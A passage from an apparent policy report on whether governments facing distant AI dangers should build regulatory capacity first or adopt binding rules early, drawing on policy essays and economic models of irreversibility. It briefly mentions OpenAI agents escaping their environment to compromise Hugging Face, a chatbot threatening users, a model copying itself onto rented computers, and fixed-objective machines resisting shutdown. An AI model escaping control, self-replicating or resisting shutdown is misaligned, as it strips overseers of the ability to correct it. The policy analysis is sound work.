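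Much depends on how sure a person with a long timeline is about it. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance of transformative AI within thirty years, with the same chance each year until it arrives. That is about 2.3 per cent a year, or about 21 per cent within ten years. She has a long timeline and still accepts the first assumption.

Somebody who is confident that nothing transformative will happen before 2056 should reject the argument as it stands, because if a good agency takes ten years to build, a government could start in 2046. Some of the listed measures would still be worthwhile for other reasons. Criminals and spies already use AI in cyberattacks, so a testing agency would have plenty to do. A whistleblower law costs little to keep in force. Avoiding a broad federal ban on state AI laws would matter more over thirty years than over ten, since Congress would be unlikely to repeal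 it. But a government would have no reason to keep a large reserve of experts for a sudden emergency.

Capacity also declines over time. Over thirty years, an agency's staff would turn over completely, and the agency would have to survive seven or eight presidential elections. Its tests would be useless long before then. A reader commenting on Bullock's article at AI Frontiers wrote that the Supreme Court had ruled on 29 June 2026 that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, which would make it harder to keep an expert staff. The comment is anonymous, but the concern applies to any American agency that has to stay competent for decades.

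Governments can also prepare for the wrong threat. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, give the example of pandemic influenza, which topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The resulting plans did not allow for a disease spread by people without symptoms, as COVID-19 was. They propose that officials imagine a wide range of crises and work out what the government would need to be able to do in each, without first deciding which is most likely.

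One study examined the government capabilities needed to respond to four kinds of AI danger: loss of control, concentration of power, cyberattacks and biological attacks. Its results are tentative, since its team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the strategies considered. For biological and cyber attacks, governments could partly rely on existing systems. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitutes, so lacking any one of them would make the whole response fail.

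If that finding holds up, existing institutions are least ready for the danger people most often call distant. Routine planning is unlikely to correct this. Mengesha and colleagues note, for example, that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years ahead.

### Slow change as a reason to invest

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They call these technologies "normal" because they brought great changes, but gradually and under human control. They argue that even if researchers invent new methods quickly, companies then have to turn them into products, and people and organisations have to change how they work. Electric power took nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station to produce noticeable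 productivity gains, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working practices around it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

They expect the greatest delay where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

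Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor think governments don't have decades to spare, partly because law is slow too. They say the slow pace of regulation is a problem even if AI spreads no faster than it does now. Their example is social media, whose harms arrived gradually and were still handled badly by governments. When a car crashes, people can usually find out why, but researchers still disagree about what recommendation algorithms have done to society. The extra time that slow adoption provides helps only if someone uses it to collect evidence.

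Narayanan and Kapoor also think research can settle some of the questions people now argue about. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment (an advanced AI acting against its makers' intentions, with disastrous results) similar, because more research might show whether the true risk is zero. They therefore want governments to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in itself, by funding research on risks, monitoring how people use AI and how it fails, and telling researchers what evidence would be useful.

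The other half of Narayanan and Kapoor's programme is resilience, which means preparing society before harm occurs so that it can limit the damage. This includes support for a free press, more technical expertise in government, early-warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They call these policies "no regret" because the measures would help whatever AI turns out to be. Many of the policies involve changes in thousands of hospitals, laboratories and utilities. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argue that organisations change slowly, which is a good reason to start early.

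Their list overlaps heavily with Winter and Bullock's, but Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations that multiply a guessed probability of disaster by its cost, since nobody has a sound basis for the probability. Winter and Bullock's 5 per cent example is a calculation of that kind. Both pairs still recommend reporting duties, whistleblower protection and more government expertise. This suggests that these measures don't depend on one theory of AI, though it doesn't show that they work.

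The two pairs disagree about who should have powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour open models and more competition, though they admit this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They oppose licensing, which they think would concentrate the market and leave everyone exposed to the same failures. They also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people reject.

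They returned to this in May 2026 in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which replied to the journalist Derek Thompson's claim that AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. They consider an intervention more extraordinary, and think it needs a stronger justification, the more of these three things it does: restrict people because of expected harm, burden companies that did not themselves do the harm, or bypass normal lawmaking through emergency orders. They doubt that restrictions on AI would last, because AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium and, they say, publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. In their view, restrictions would buy only a few months, so it is urgent to strengthen hospitals, power grids and small government offices before attackers have the same tools.

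This essay also concedes that slow diffusion, though it protects workers from sudden upheaval, doesn't protect anyone from misuse, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before using a new model. Its timeline of decades therefore applies to AI's effects on the economy, and cyber defence has to move much faster.

The same limit may apply to misalignment. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a badly behaved system to fail in minor roles long before anyone trusts it with important ones. But the OpenAI agents that compromised Hugging Face in 2026 had escaped from OpenAI's own environment, and they did not need to be trusted with an important role first. The incident is evidence against the view in *AI as Normal Technology* that deployment is the main source of risk.

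*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay, argues that slow adoption is evidence about the institutions adopting AI, not about AI itself. It adds that some software companies now write very little code by hand, which fits poorly with the essay's claim about how much human work AI products still need. But it allows that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right for other reasons.

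Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and they think the American government is bad at all of this. By contrast, a president can restrict a few companies by order, which is one reason extraordinary action is tempting. For resilience to work, the government first has to rebuild its ability to legislate, fund and coordinate.

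### Amodei's two stages

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), uses the Collingridge dilemma to explain the record of his company, Anthropic. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but not what form the risks would take, how to test for them or how to reduce them. Laws written then might have created useless paperwork and missed the main dangers. He says Anthropic has run into this problem with its own voluntary safety policy. If it set rigid requirements for future models, ones that mattered very little could easily take up 95 per cent of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks were left out. Such mistakes are much harder to correct in a statute than in a company's own policy.

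Anthropic therefore backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. It planned to use what companies disclosed to write precise rules later. Amodei now believes it is time to write them, mainly because Mythos Preview showed that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity.

He wants a system like the one for aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model's release only if the test results were unacceptable, and there would be safeguards against political favouritism. He thinks stricter measures may become necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material, but that it is too early to write them.

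By his own account, only the cyber risk has clearly arrived. He believes that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting on its own may not be far behind. If regulation is early until a danger has taken a definite shape, then most of his proposal is early regulation, because only the cyber risk has done so far. A reasonable defence is that one testing system can cover all four risks, and building it four times would be wasteful. But this is an argument for acting before the evidence is complete, and it would have had some force in 2024 too.

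The compute threshold is also a strange choice for someone who worries about rules going out of date, since Leicht's objection to training-based thresholds applies to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises the same problem.

Amodei has an obvious commercial interest, since Anthropic sells frontier models. It also published its own legislative proposal alongside the essay and promised substantial money to promote it. LeCun's complaint that rules favour the largest companies applies, since Anthropic already tests its models. The evidence Amodei finds most persuasive also comes from his own company's product. But his proposal would let the government block Anthropic's releases, and a firm that cared only about selling models would be unlikely to ask for that. His interest is a reason to have people who don't work for him check the details of the bill, such as who qualifies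 as a tester and where the threshold falls.

### Whether "capacity first" suits the industry

AI companies have few reasons to fear a programme that collects reports from them and postpones strict rules. Future of Life Institute's *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*, a podcast episode with Bullock, has a segment on this concern. In his article, Bullock acknowledges that he expects public capacity to benefit AI companies. He argues that if the public suddenly demanded regulation, companies might prefer a government that could regulate competently and precisely.

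*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives reasons to be suspicious of demands for more evidence. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used such demands for years to delay regulation. A prominent call for evidence-based AI policy had seventeen authors, five of whom had ties to industry that the article did not disclose. Companies also hold much of the evidence. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong.

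Casper and colleagues argue that governments should start with laws that produce evidence rather than go straight to strict rules, and they list fifteen goals for such laws. They quote Narayanan and Kapoor as examples of people who want a high standard of proof, but *AI as Normal Technology* also recommends "evidence-seeking policies". Their criticism therefore applies mainly to people who ask for evidence but oppose any duty to supply it. It largely does not apply to Winter and Bullock's list, provided that the duties are legal ones.

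A more serious worry is that the easy steps will replace the hard ones. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) studied how one American state began to govern AI. Visible measures that the executive could adopt quickly took effect first. Ways to obtain a binding remedy lagged because they needed legal definitions and new statutory authority, and their value would appear mainly after somebody was harmed. An interviewee said that some commitments had to wait because the staff responsible for them were already overstretched, which supports Winter and Bullock's claim that a shortage of staff holds up regulation. But the delay is also what one would expect if governments find the visible first steps satisfying enough to stop there. The study covers only one state, so it can't establish how common this is.

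### When governments would use the option

Unlike an option on a share, Winter and Bullock's option to act has no price or expiry date set in advance. They want governments to act if it becomes clear that AI poses an intolerable risk to public safety or national security, but Bullock admits that he can't promise everyone will agree on when that has happened. Narayanan and Kapoor would watch how fast people adopt new AI applications, and they want governments to be ready to change course, but they give no figure that would trigger a change. Amodei did announce that the time to act had come, but only after his company had built the model that convinced him.

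A commenter at AI Frontiers called this the harder problem. Another pointed out that some harms never produce such a moment. An automated system might rank a job applicant 47th when she should have been 12th, or charge a borrower slightly too much, and nobody would sue over any single decision.

Triggers would indicate when to act, but Mengesha and colleagues warn that people may disagree about where a threshold lies or whether a model has crossed it, and such disputes can block action. At present, they say, companies' published thresholds differ substantially and nobody can reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. They suggest settling other questions first. If an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers tonight, who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what law would let it shut the computers down? Officials can answer these questions without agreeing on how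 likely the event is.

The strategy has a gap in legal powers. The *International AI Safety Report* observes that the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years, so legislators have to start years before they need a law. Yet most of the measures on Winter and Bullock's list would inform officials about a dangerous model without letting them stop its release. Winter and Bullock approve of triggers in general but don't propose a particular one. A well-informed agency might therefore have to wait for Congress even after the evidence became clear.

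*Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI policy, gives some reason to doubt that governments would act in time. Most respondents expected AI to outpace governments' ability to regulate it within the next decade, although they thought this very undesirable. They also thought it rather unlikely that governments would significantly restrict ever larger and more capable models for safety reasons. These are opinions, but they come from people who follow one of the world's most active regulators. A legislature could guard against the delay by acting now to let an agency block a release under stated conditions. That would mean passing a binding rule before the danger arrives.

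## The case for binding rules long before the danger

A government that understands AI well but has no power to stop a release would have to pass a law after the danger became clear. People who want binding rules early think that would be too late, even if AI that could escape human control is decades away. Some of their reasons support much milder rules than others do.

### Laws are slower than laboratories

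In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared a Turing Award with LeCun, answered people who think human-level AI is far off. He wrote that nobody knows when it will arrive, and that laws, regulators and treaties take many years, sometimes decades, to put in place. He also noted that before ChatGPT appeared, most AI researchers, himself included, thought its abilities were decades away. If experts can be that wrong, a government that waits for them to agree on a date may have only two or three years to do work that takes ten.

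Bengio gives no figures for how long treaties take, but two well-known examples support him. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy ozone, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. An AI treaty might be harder, because software is easy to change and hide. Bengio suggests building controls into the most advanced chips, which few companies can make, so that the chips run only approved code. This work would have to start early, because older chips without the controls would stay in use for years. He admits it could fail if training became vastly cheaper. It would also fail if a model's weights were badly guarded, because people can run and modify a stolen model without the best chips.

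National laws can be slow too. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces Britain's hesitation back to 2016, when a House of Commons committee judged that further study should come before regulation. A new government promised in 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models. It had not done so when Ritchie and colleagues wrote, and its *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 lists no such bill. Yet Britain set up an AI Safety Institute within about a year of ChatGPT's release. A government can therefore recruit experts fairly quickly but may take much longer to pass a law, which is a reason not to leave the law until last. Much of the British delay was a choice, though, because ministers wanted light rules. A government that wanted strict ones might have moved faster.

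### The asteroid and the alien message

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that the right time to start work on a problem depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, he wrote, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin, because nobody could say in advance how long the work would take. Russell was replying to the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had compared worry about superintelligent machines to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Russell thought a better comparison was a plan to move everybody to Mars without considering what they would breathe there.

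Russell's argument does not depend on a short timeline. In Scientific American, he granted that there were probably decades to plan, but he warned against confidence about dates. He recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of power from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, the day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

Russell's other analogy fits AI better than the asteroid does, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and mass, so engineers know roughly what they have to deflect. Time's *Stuart Russell* recounts the analogy from his book *Human Compatible*, in which an alien civilisation emails humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years and gets an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office. The date is vague and people know nothing about the visitors. They wouldn't know whether to train soldiers or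 translators, but they would obviously be foolish to ignore the message.

Both analogies are good reasons to start work, but neither shows what a law should forbid. An asteroid programme mostly needs money and engineers. Russell likewise ends his 2019 article by asking researchers to replace the usual way of building AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective and so has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. LeCun could agree to that and still oppose early law. The better argument for law is that AI, unlike an asteroid, is something people build. Companies decide each year what to build next, and a law can change those decisions.

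### Opposition grows while officials study

Wansley (2016), in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, explains why American agencies tend to miss their chance to regulate a new technology. Before an agency can issue a rule, it must answer public comments, weigh costs against benefits, and be ready to defend its reasons in court. This requires facts that nobody has yet. So the agency waits, and meanwhile small firms grow, hire more workers, and form a trade association with experienced lobbyists. When the facts arrive, the industry may be able to block the rule. Wansley says he can't prove this in general and relies on cases, mainly fracking and e-cigarettes.

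The public can become attached to a technology as well. Wansley imagines that mobile phones had turned out to cause cancer. In 1990 the United States had about 5 million wireless subscribers, and he thinks restrictions would probably have been politically possible then. Later, users would have resisted them even without lobbying. He is less sure that this public attachment justifies early action, because a later majority has a claim to decide for itself. The same doubt applies to AI rules that a legislature writes now for people living in 2050.

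Wansley proposes temporarily banning a risky technology outside official experiments. When the experiments ended, the agency would have to write a rule or lift the ban. But he says experiments may be impossible or unethical for catastrophic risks, and that a ban lasting through decades of hidden risk would hardly be temporary. His account of how agencies lose their chance to regulate therefore applies to distant AI dangers better than his solution does.

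The AI industry also probably no longer counts as young. Bengio wrote in 2024 that technology lobbyists had already deflected or weakened legislation in many countries. Companies already have a reason to fight limits even on systems that nobody sells yet. No customer would lose anything from such limits, which should reduce resistance, but investors are paying for data centres in the hope of such systems.

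A disaster can also make it possible to regulate an established industry. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) uses the Collingridge dilemma to defend early binding rules, with the EU's AI Act as the model. Its main example from medicine is thalidomide, a drug that caused severe deformities in more than 10,000 babies, after which the United States required rigorous clinical trials. Thierer could cite this case too, because the late regulation worked. But waiting did great harm, even though the harm could be traced to one drug and stopped. After a loss of control over AI, there might be no one able to legislate.

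### Demanding proof first

When he vetoed SB 1047, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wrote that AI rules must rest on empirical evidence. Several members of Congress had told him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Casper and colleagues argue that requiring strong evidence before regulating makes that evidence harder to get. They report that, as of February 2025, the United States had no national law requiring developers to report incidents or assess risks, so national law did not oblige developers to produce the evidence Newsom wanted.

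Casper and colleagues also think the available evidence is skewed towards dangers that have happened before and are easy to measure. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it was destroyed in 1986, and that record was one reason engineers neglected warnings. Companies have a motive to avoid creating evidence, too. The paper quotes legal advice warning firms that an engineer's email about a design fault may later persuade a jury against them. If the law makes every developer document its risks, and courts can compare the documents, keeping quiet is no longer the safer choice.

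But Casper and colleagues draw a distinction that weakens their argument as a case for strict rules. They separate "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers may do, as a ban on a food ingredient does, from "process" regulation, which governs how they do it, as nutrition labels do. They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, though not always a decisive one. They think it is a reason to hurry with process regulation, and all fifteen of their goals are of that kind.

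There is little left to argue about on duties of this kind. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, including Narayanan, argue that policy should help produce evidence as well as follow it, and that disagreement among experts can be a reason to produce more. Bommasani acknowledged in a Stanford HAI interview, *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, that evidence-based policy has failed in other fields. None of this by itself justifies a power to block a model.

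### The precautionary principle, strong and weak

People usually invoke the precautionary principle to justify such a power when the evidence is thin. The best-known weak version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This removes one excuse for delay but doesn't require any particular measure.

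The strong version of the precautionary principle bans a technology until whoever wants to use it has shown that it is safe. Wansley objects that this gives no clear answer when a technology reduces some risks while creating others. A model that finds software flaws helps attackers break into hospital systems and helps hospitals repair them, so nobody can show that either releasing it or banning it is safe.

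Bengio uses both versions. He wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about, which shifts the burden of proof but doesn't specify what the law should do. He applies the strong version to only one kind of experiment, writing that if humanity could coordinate perfectly, it could avoid any experiment with a non-trivial risk of creating an uncontrolled human-level AI. To show that he isn't demanding action on a tiny probability, he cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of AI causing extinction-level harm at 5 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the figure as a guess. Bengio agrees that such surveys are not enough to settle policy, but thinks a danger this large deserves attention even when nobody can calculate its probability.

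If uncontrollable AI is a long way off, a strong precautionary ban on it would burden almost no one today, because no one could yet build such a system. But the ban would be hard to draft, because legislators would have to describe a system that doesn't exist. If they described it too broadly, they would also ban useful models built in the meantime.

The weak version of the precautionary principle fits easily with building regulatory capacity first. Winter and Bullock criticise European precaution for producing rules that officials can't enforce, but reporting duties and a testing agency are cost-effective measures of the sort the Rio Declaration covers. The remaining dispute is whether a legal power to stop a release is also cost-effective enough to adopt before there is proof.

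### One law for near and distant harms

A legislature might avoid that dispute by passing rules that today's harms already justify. Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, give the example of red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. It can catch toxic answers now, and it also reveals how a model behaves in unfamiliar situations and how easily people can manipulate it. They argue that government screening before release and liability for harm would also address both present harms and future risks. Amending an existing law to cover new dangers is easier than passing a new one.

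Ritchie and colleagues describe how concern about bias and discrimination led the British government to rely on existing regulators and to govern the use of AI rather than its development. When ChatGPT raised fears about the most powerful models, that framework could do little to address them. A test for bias in a hiring tool won't reveal whether a model can escape from its developer's own environment, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026. Rules for present harms can also help with later dangers when they apply to developers, but the overlap is much smaller for rules on employers, schools or hospitals.

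Some of the side effects are also contested. Laws on immediate harms might deter open-source development, which is harder to regulate, and Tokson and colleagues count this as a possible benefit. LeCun would consider it a reason to oppose those laws.

### What a rule written now could require

*Regulation of Inchoate Technologies* (2010), an essay in the Houston Law Review, argues that the less a technology has taken shape, the harder it is to regulate and the more regulators should hold back. This is the most serious objection to early limits on AI. A precise rule will probably describe the wrong system, and a vague one gives officials power before they know how to use it. Mistakes can also harm the public. Marchant argues in *Lessons for New Technologies* that discriminatory regulation and stigma have kept people from the benefits of biotechnology and nanotechnology.

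The best answer is to choose rules that don't depend on how AI works. A requirement to secure model weights is a good candidate, because it makes sense as long as a system is a file that is expensive to create and cheap to copy. A binding duty would go further than Casper and colleagues, who would only make developers document their security, or Winter and Bullock, who would keep the standards voluntary. The duty is worth having now because of cyberattacks and spying. But a model stolen in 2026 would be of little use in 2056, so the duty would help against distant dangers through the trained inspectors and secure buildings it left behind. The duty would also do nothing about companies that publish their weights, unless the law restricted publication too.

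A requirement that companies be able to shut their systems down is similar. Casper and colleagues ask developers to document whether they have shutdown procedures. A stricter law could forbid a company to run a frontier model that it can't switch off, whatever the model's design. If Russell is right about machines with fixed objectives, complying would become harder as systems improved, and a company that could no longer comply would have to stop running its model.

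Other proposals do worse. A limit on training compute has the weakness that Leicht described. A duty to prove that a model will always follow its makers' intentions would apply to any design. But Bengio himself says that nobody knows how to achieve this for human-level AI, so the duty would amount to a ban.

That leaves the power to stop a release. Bengio points to the Federal Aviation Administration, which works under broad principles and can adapt its requirements as aircraft change. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* likewise recommends adaptive rules as the default for new technologies when information is poor and outcomes could be extreme. Adaptive rules are less likely to go out of date, but they add to the worry about discretion, because officials who can revise the conditions can also stretch them. Ball's fear that interest groups would take over an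 AI regulator is a reason to limit the power to a few named dangers and to make it expire unless the legislature renews it. With those limits, people who expect nothing dangerous before 2056 would lose little by accepting the power, because if they are right, officials would have no reason to use it against loss of control for thirty years.

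## How a longer timeline changes the value of acting now

Thirty extra years can be a reason to act now or to wait, depending on what happens during them. People will learn more about the danger, so later rules will be better. But AI may also become harder to change, so later rules may cost more. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, mostly for dams, forests and pollution, and a few have recently applied it to AI.

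Some well-informed people, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, expect AI to take decades to transform society. The chance that it happens much sooner is a separate argument for acting now, so the rest of this section covers only the case where the danger is at least two decades away. The danger here is a lasting loss of human control over very capable systems, not the cyberattacks that are already happening.

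### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will value it and it can't be restored afterwards. The economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year.

Suppose a dam would be worth 100. The valley it would flood has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 20, if later generations care little about it, and a 40 per cent chance of being worth 180, if they care a great deal. The valley is worth 84 on average, so an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits favours the dam. But suppose people will know the valley's value in ten years, and delaying the dam until then would cost 5 in lost electricity. A planner who waits will build the dam, then worth 95, if the valley is worth 20, and keep the valley if it is worth 180.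 Waiting is therefore worth 129 on average, which is 29 more than building now.

The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying a decision to commit to an irreversible action. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger 2014) explains that economists use two versions of the idea. For someone deciding whether to dam a valley, the first version measures what the information is worth once she has already kept the valley. Without the information, she would end up building the dam for a payoff of 95, and having it raises her payoff by 34. The second version is the net gain from postponing, which is 29 after subtracting the 5 that delay costs. People who want to delay AI rules often describe the first version and forget to subtract the cost of delay.

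Waiting has this value only if the planner might do something different after learning more. If she would build the dam whatever she found out, waiting would simply lose 5.

### Rules can also be irreversible

This reasoning favours going slowly with AI if AI is the dam, but going slowly with regulation if a binding AI law is the dam. Pindyck (1998) pointed out in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* that environmental policy usually involves both kinds of irreversibility. One reason to wait is that a law against pollution makes power companies buy equipment they can't resell, which wastes their money if the pollution proves harmless. One reason to act is that some pollution lasts for centuries, so each year of delay does damage that no later law can undo. Pindyck's models show which reason is stronger under particular assumptions.

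In one of his examples, ending emissions of a pollutant would cost an unrecoverable $2 billion, and the pollutant does $20 of damage per ton. If the future is certain, his formula makes ending emissions worthwhile once the damage passes $16 a ton, so the government should act at once. But if the damage per ton fluctuates unpredictably by about 20 per cent a year, the government should wait until the damage reaches $32 a ton. If it fluctuates by 40 per cent a year, the threshold rises to almost $60.

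How long the harm lasts matters too. In a second example, the government should act when the stock of pollution reaches 6.7 million tons if none of it ever disperses, but can wait until the stock reaches about 13 million tons if 2 per cent disperses each year.

More uncertainty meant more delay in all of Pindyck's models. LeCun and Ball could cite this result, but it depends heavily on the assumption, which Pindyck says may be extreme, that nobody can ever recover the policy's cost. Under that assumption, adopting the policy commits society to all its future costs, while another year of inaction adds only one more year of emissions. If a legislature can repeal a rule and companies can then return to their earlier practices, much of the reason to wait disappears. This is a good argument for Collingridge's correctable decisions in law as well as in engineering.

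In Pindyck's model, pollution also builds up gradually and never reaches a point where control becomes impossible. Losing control of AI might be more like a climate tipping point. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes a simple climate example in which waiting can be best if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while acting early is better if they learn slowly and a tipping point could come fast. Even so, Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, notes that the irreversibility of policy is often stronger than that of environmental damage, partly because governments find it politically hard to change course.

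Nuclear power policy was hard to undo, and it shows that a rule meant to control a technology can also entrench it. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) reports that American researchers in the 1950s were working on dozens of reactor types. By 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for proven designs, and safety rules also favored them. Light-water reactors became the dominant design worldwide, although even at the time experts did not consider them the most promising for safety or efficiency.

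Bryan and Teodoridis conclude that governments should restrict AI developers in advance only when the harms are specific, foreseeable and preventable. They say the theoretical literature much more strongly supports making companies pay for harm afterwards. Such liability works if there is a court to hear the case and a company able to pay, so it would be much less useful against a loss of control that destroyed both.

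### What economic models of AI conclude

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology might turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be greater the more capable the technology has become. Each year without a disaster makes one look less likely.

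In their numerical example, there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, in which case it arrives after 20 years on average. Half the sectors that have switched to the technology can't switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, society should take about 40 years to adopt the technology fully if its output grows at 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 per cent. Faster growth is a reason for slower adoption because it makes a disaster worse and makes future output so valuable that the loss from a short delay is small by comparison.

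Private firms would adopt the technology too quickly because they would bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use sector by sector, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a good record elsewhere.

Their formula for the tax gives some idea of the effect of a longer timeline. Suppose that a disaster, if it is coming, arrives after 40 years on average instead of 20. The right tax then starts at half the level. But a quiet year is weaker evidence of safety when trouble was less likely to come so soon, and the technology keeps getting more powerful. With the 20-year average, the tax eventually fades to nothing, but with the 40-year average it never does, and after about thirty quiet years it is the higher of the two. So on these assumptions, a more distant danger is a reason for milder restraint now and for keeping some restraint in place much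 longer.

These results don't apply neatly to loss of control. Acemoglu and Lensman were considering harms like disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks. Their model also assumes a risk-neutral planner, and they note that Charles Jones's 2023 model of AI and extinction produces very different results depending on how much people dislike risk. They ask readers to interpret their conclusions with caution.

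They also assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed no matter how much they use the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, where harms appear only when people use AI. Learning by doing can make it better to adopt AI sooner.

Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, that it also does damage of 3 in each period if it is harmful, and that the second period counts 90 per cent as much as the first. If people could not learn whether AI is harmful, they should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below a third. If they can learn by using it and withdraw it afterwards, they should adopt it fully even if the chance of harm is as high as 49 per cent, because any damage would last only one period.

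If people can't withdraw AI, the answer depends on how optimistic they were to begin with. At a 30 per cent chance of harm, they should start with about 59 per cent of full use instead of all of it. At 36 per cent, they should start with about 44 per cent instead of none. (The simplified conditions in Gans's draft contain algebra slips, so these figures come from its payoff formulas.)

Learning by doing is a weak reason to wait before regulating distant dangers, because people learn only about the systems they use. People who adopt today's assistants will learn about bad advice and lost jobs, but much less about a system nobody has built. Gans says that the harms behind recent calls for regulation resemble those people feared from computers and the internet, and that worries about catastrophe mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking).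 Lab learning probably fits those worries more closely than learning by doing, and in his model it never makes faster adoption better.

Gans also recommends investing early in ways to reduce harm, which he compares to buying insurance. One of his examples is a library of historical records with timestamps that nobody can alter, so that people could later expose AI forgeries. Some measures like this are worth taking early because they won't be possible later. An archive made in 2050 couldn't be used to verify records from 2024, because nobody could prove that they hadn't been forged before they were archived.

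Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology that it can't scale back down. The firm may know more than the regulator and care less about harm than society does. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how fast the firm can scale up and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. Among the policies with that guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would still want to follow later, so it doesn't need to bind itself in advance. They add that slower scaling gives governments time to build institutions and researchers time to make the technology safer.

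Such a cap works only if a regulator can measure how far a firm has scaled up and make the firm stop. A government that favors a cap therefore first needs the ability to test and the legal authority, even if it doesn't want to limit any firm yet.

### A worked example

The models above are mostly about how fast to adopt AI. The example below, created for this report with invented numbers, compares the three positions on regulation. It can show what the choice depends on, but not which choice is right for AI.

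Suppose effective control of AI would cost 1 unit if a government imposed it today, counting everything companies and their customers would have to give up or rebuild. Entrenchment raises that cost at a yearly rate *g*, and future costs are discounted at a yearly rate *r*. People won't learn whether control is necessary until year *t*, and the probability that it is necessary is *p*.

Strict rules now cost 1, whether or not they prove necessary.

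Waiting costs nothing until year *t*, when there is a chance *p* that the government has to impose control at the higher price. Discounted to today, the expected cost of waiting is *p*·e^((*g*−*r*)*t*).

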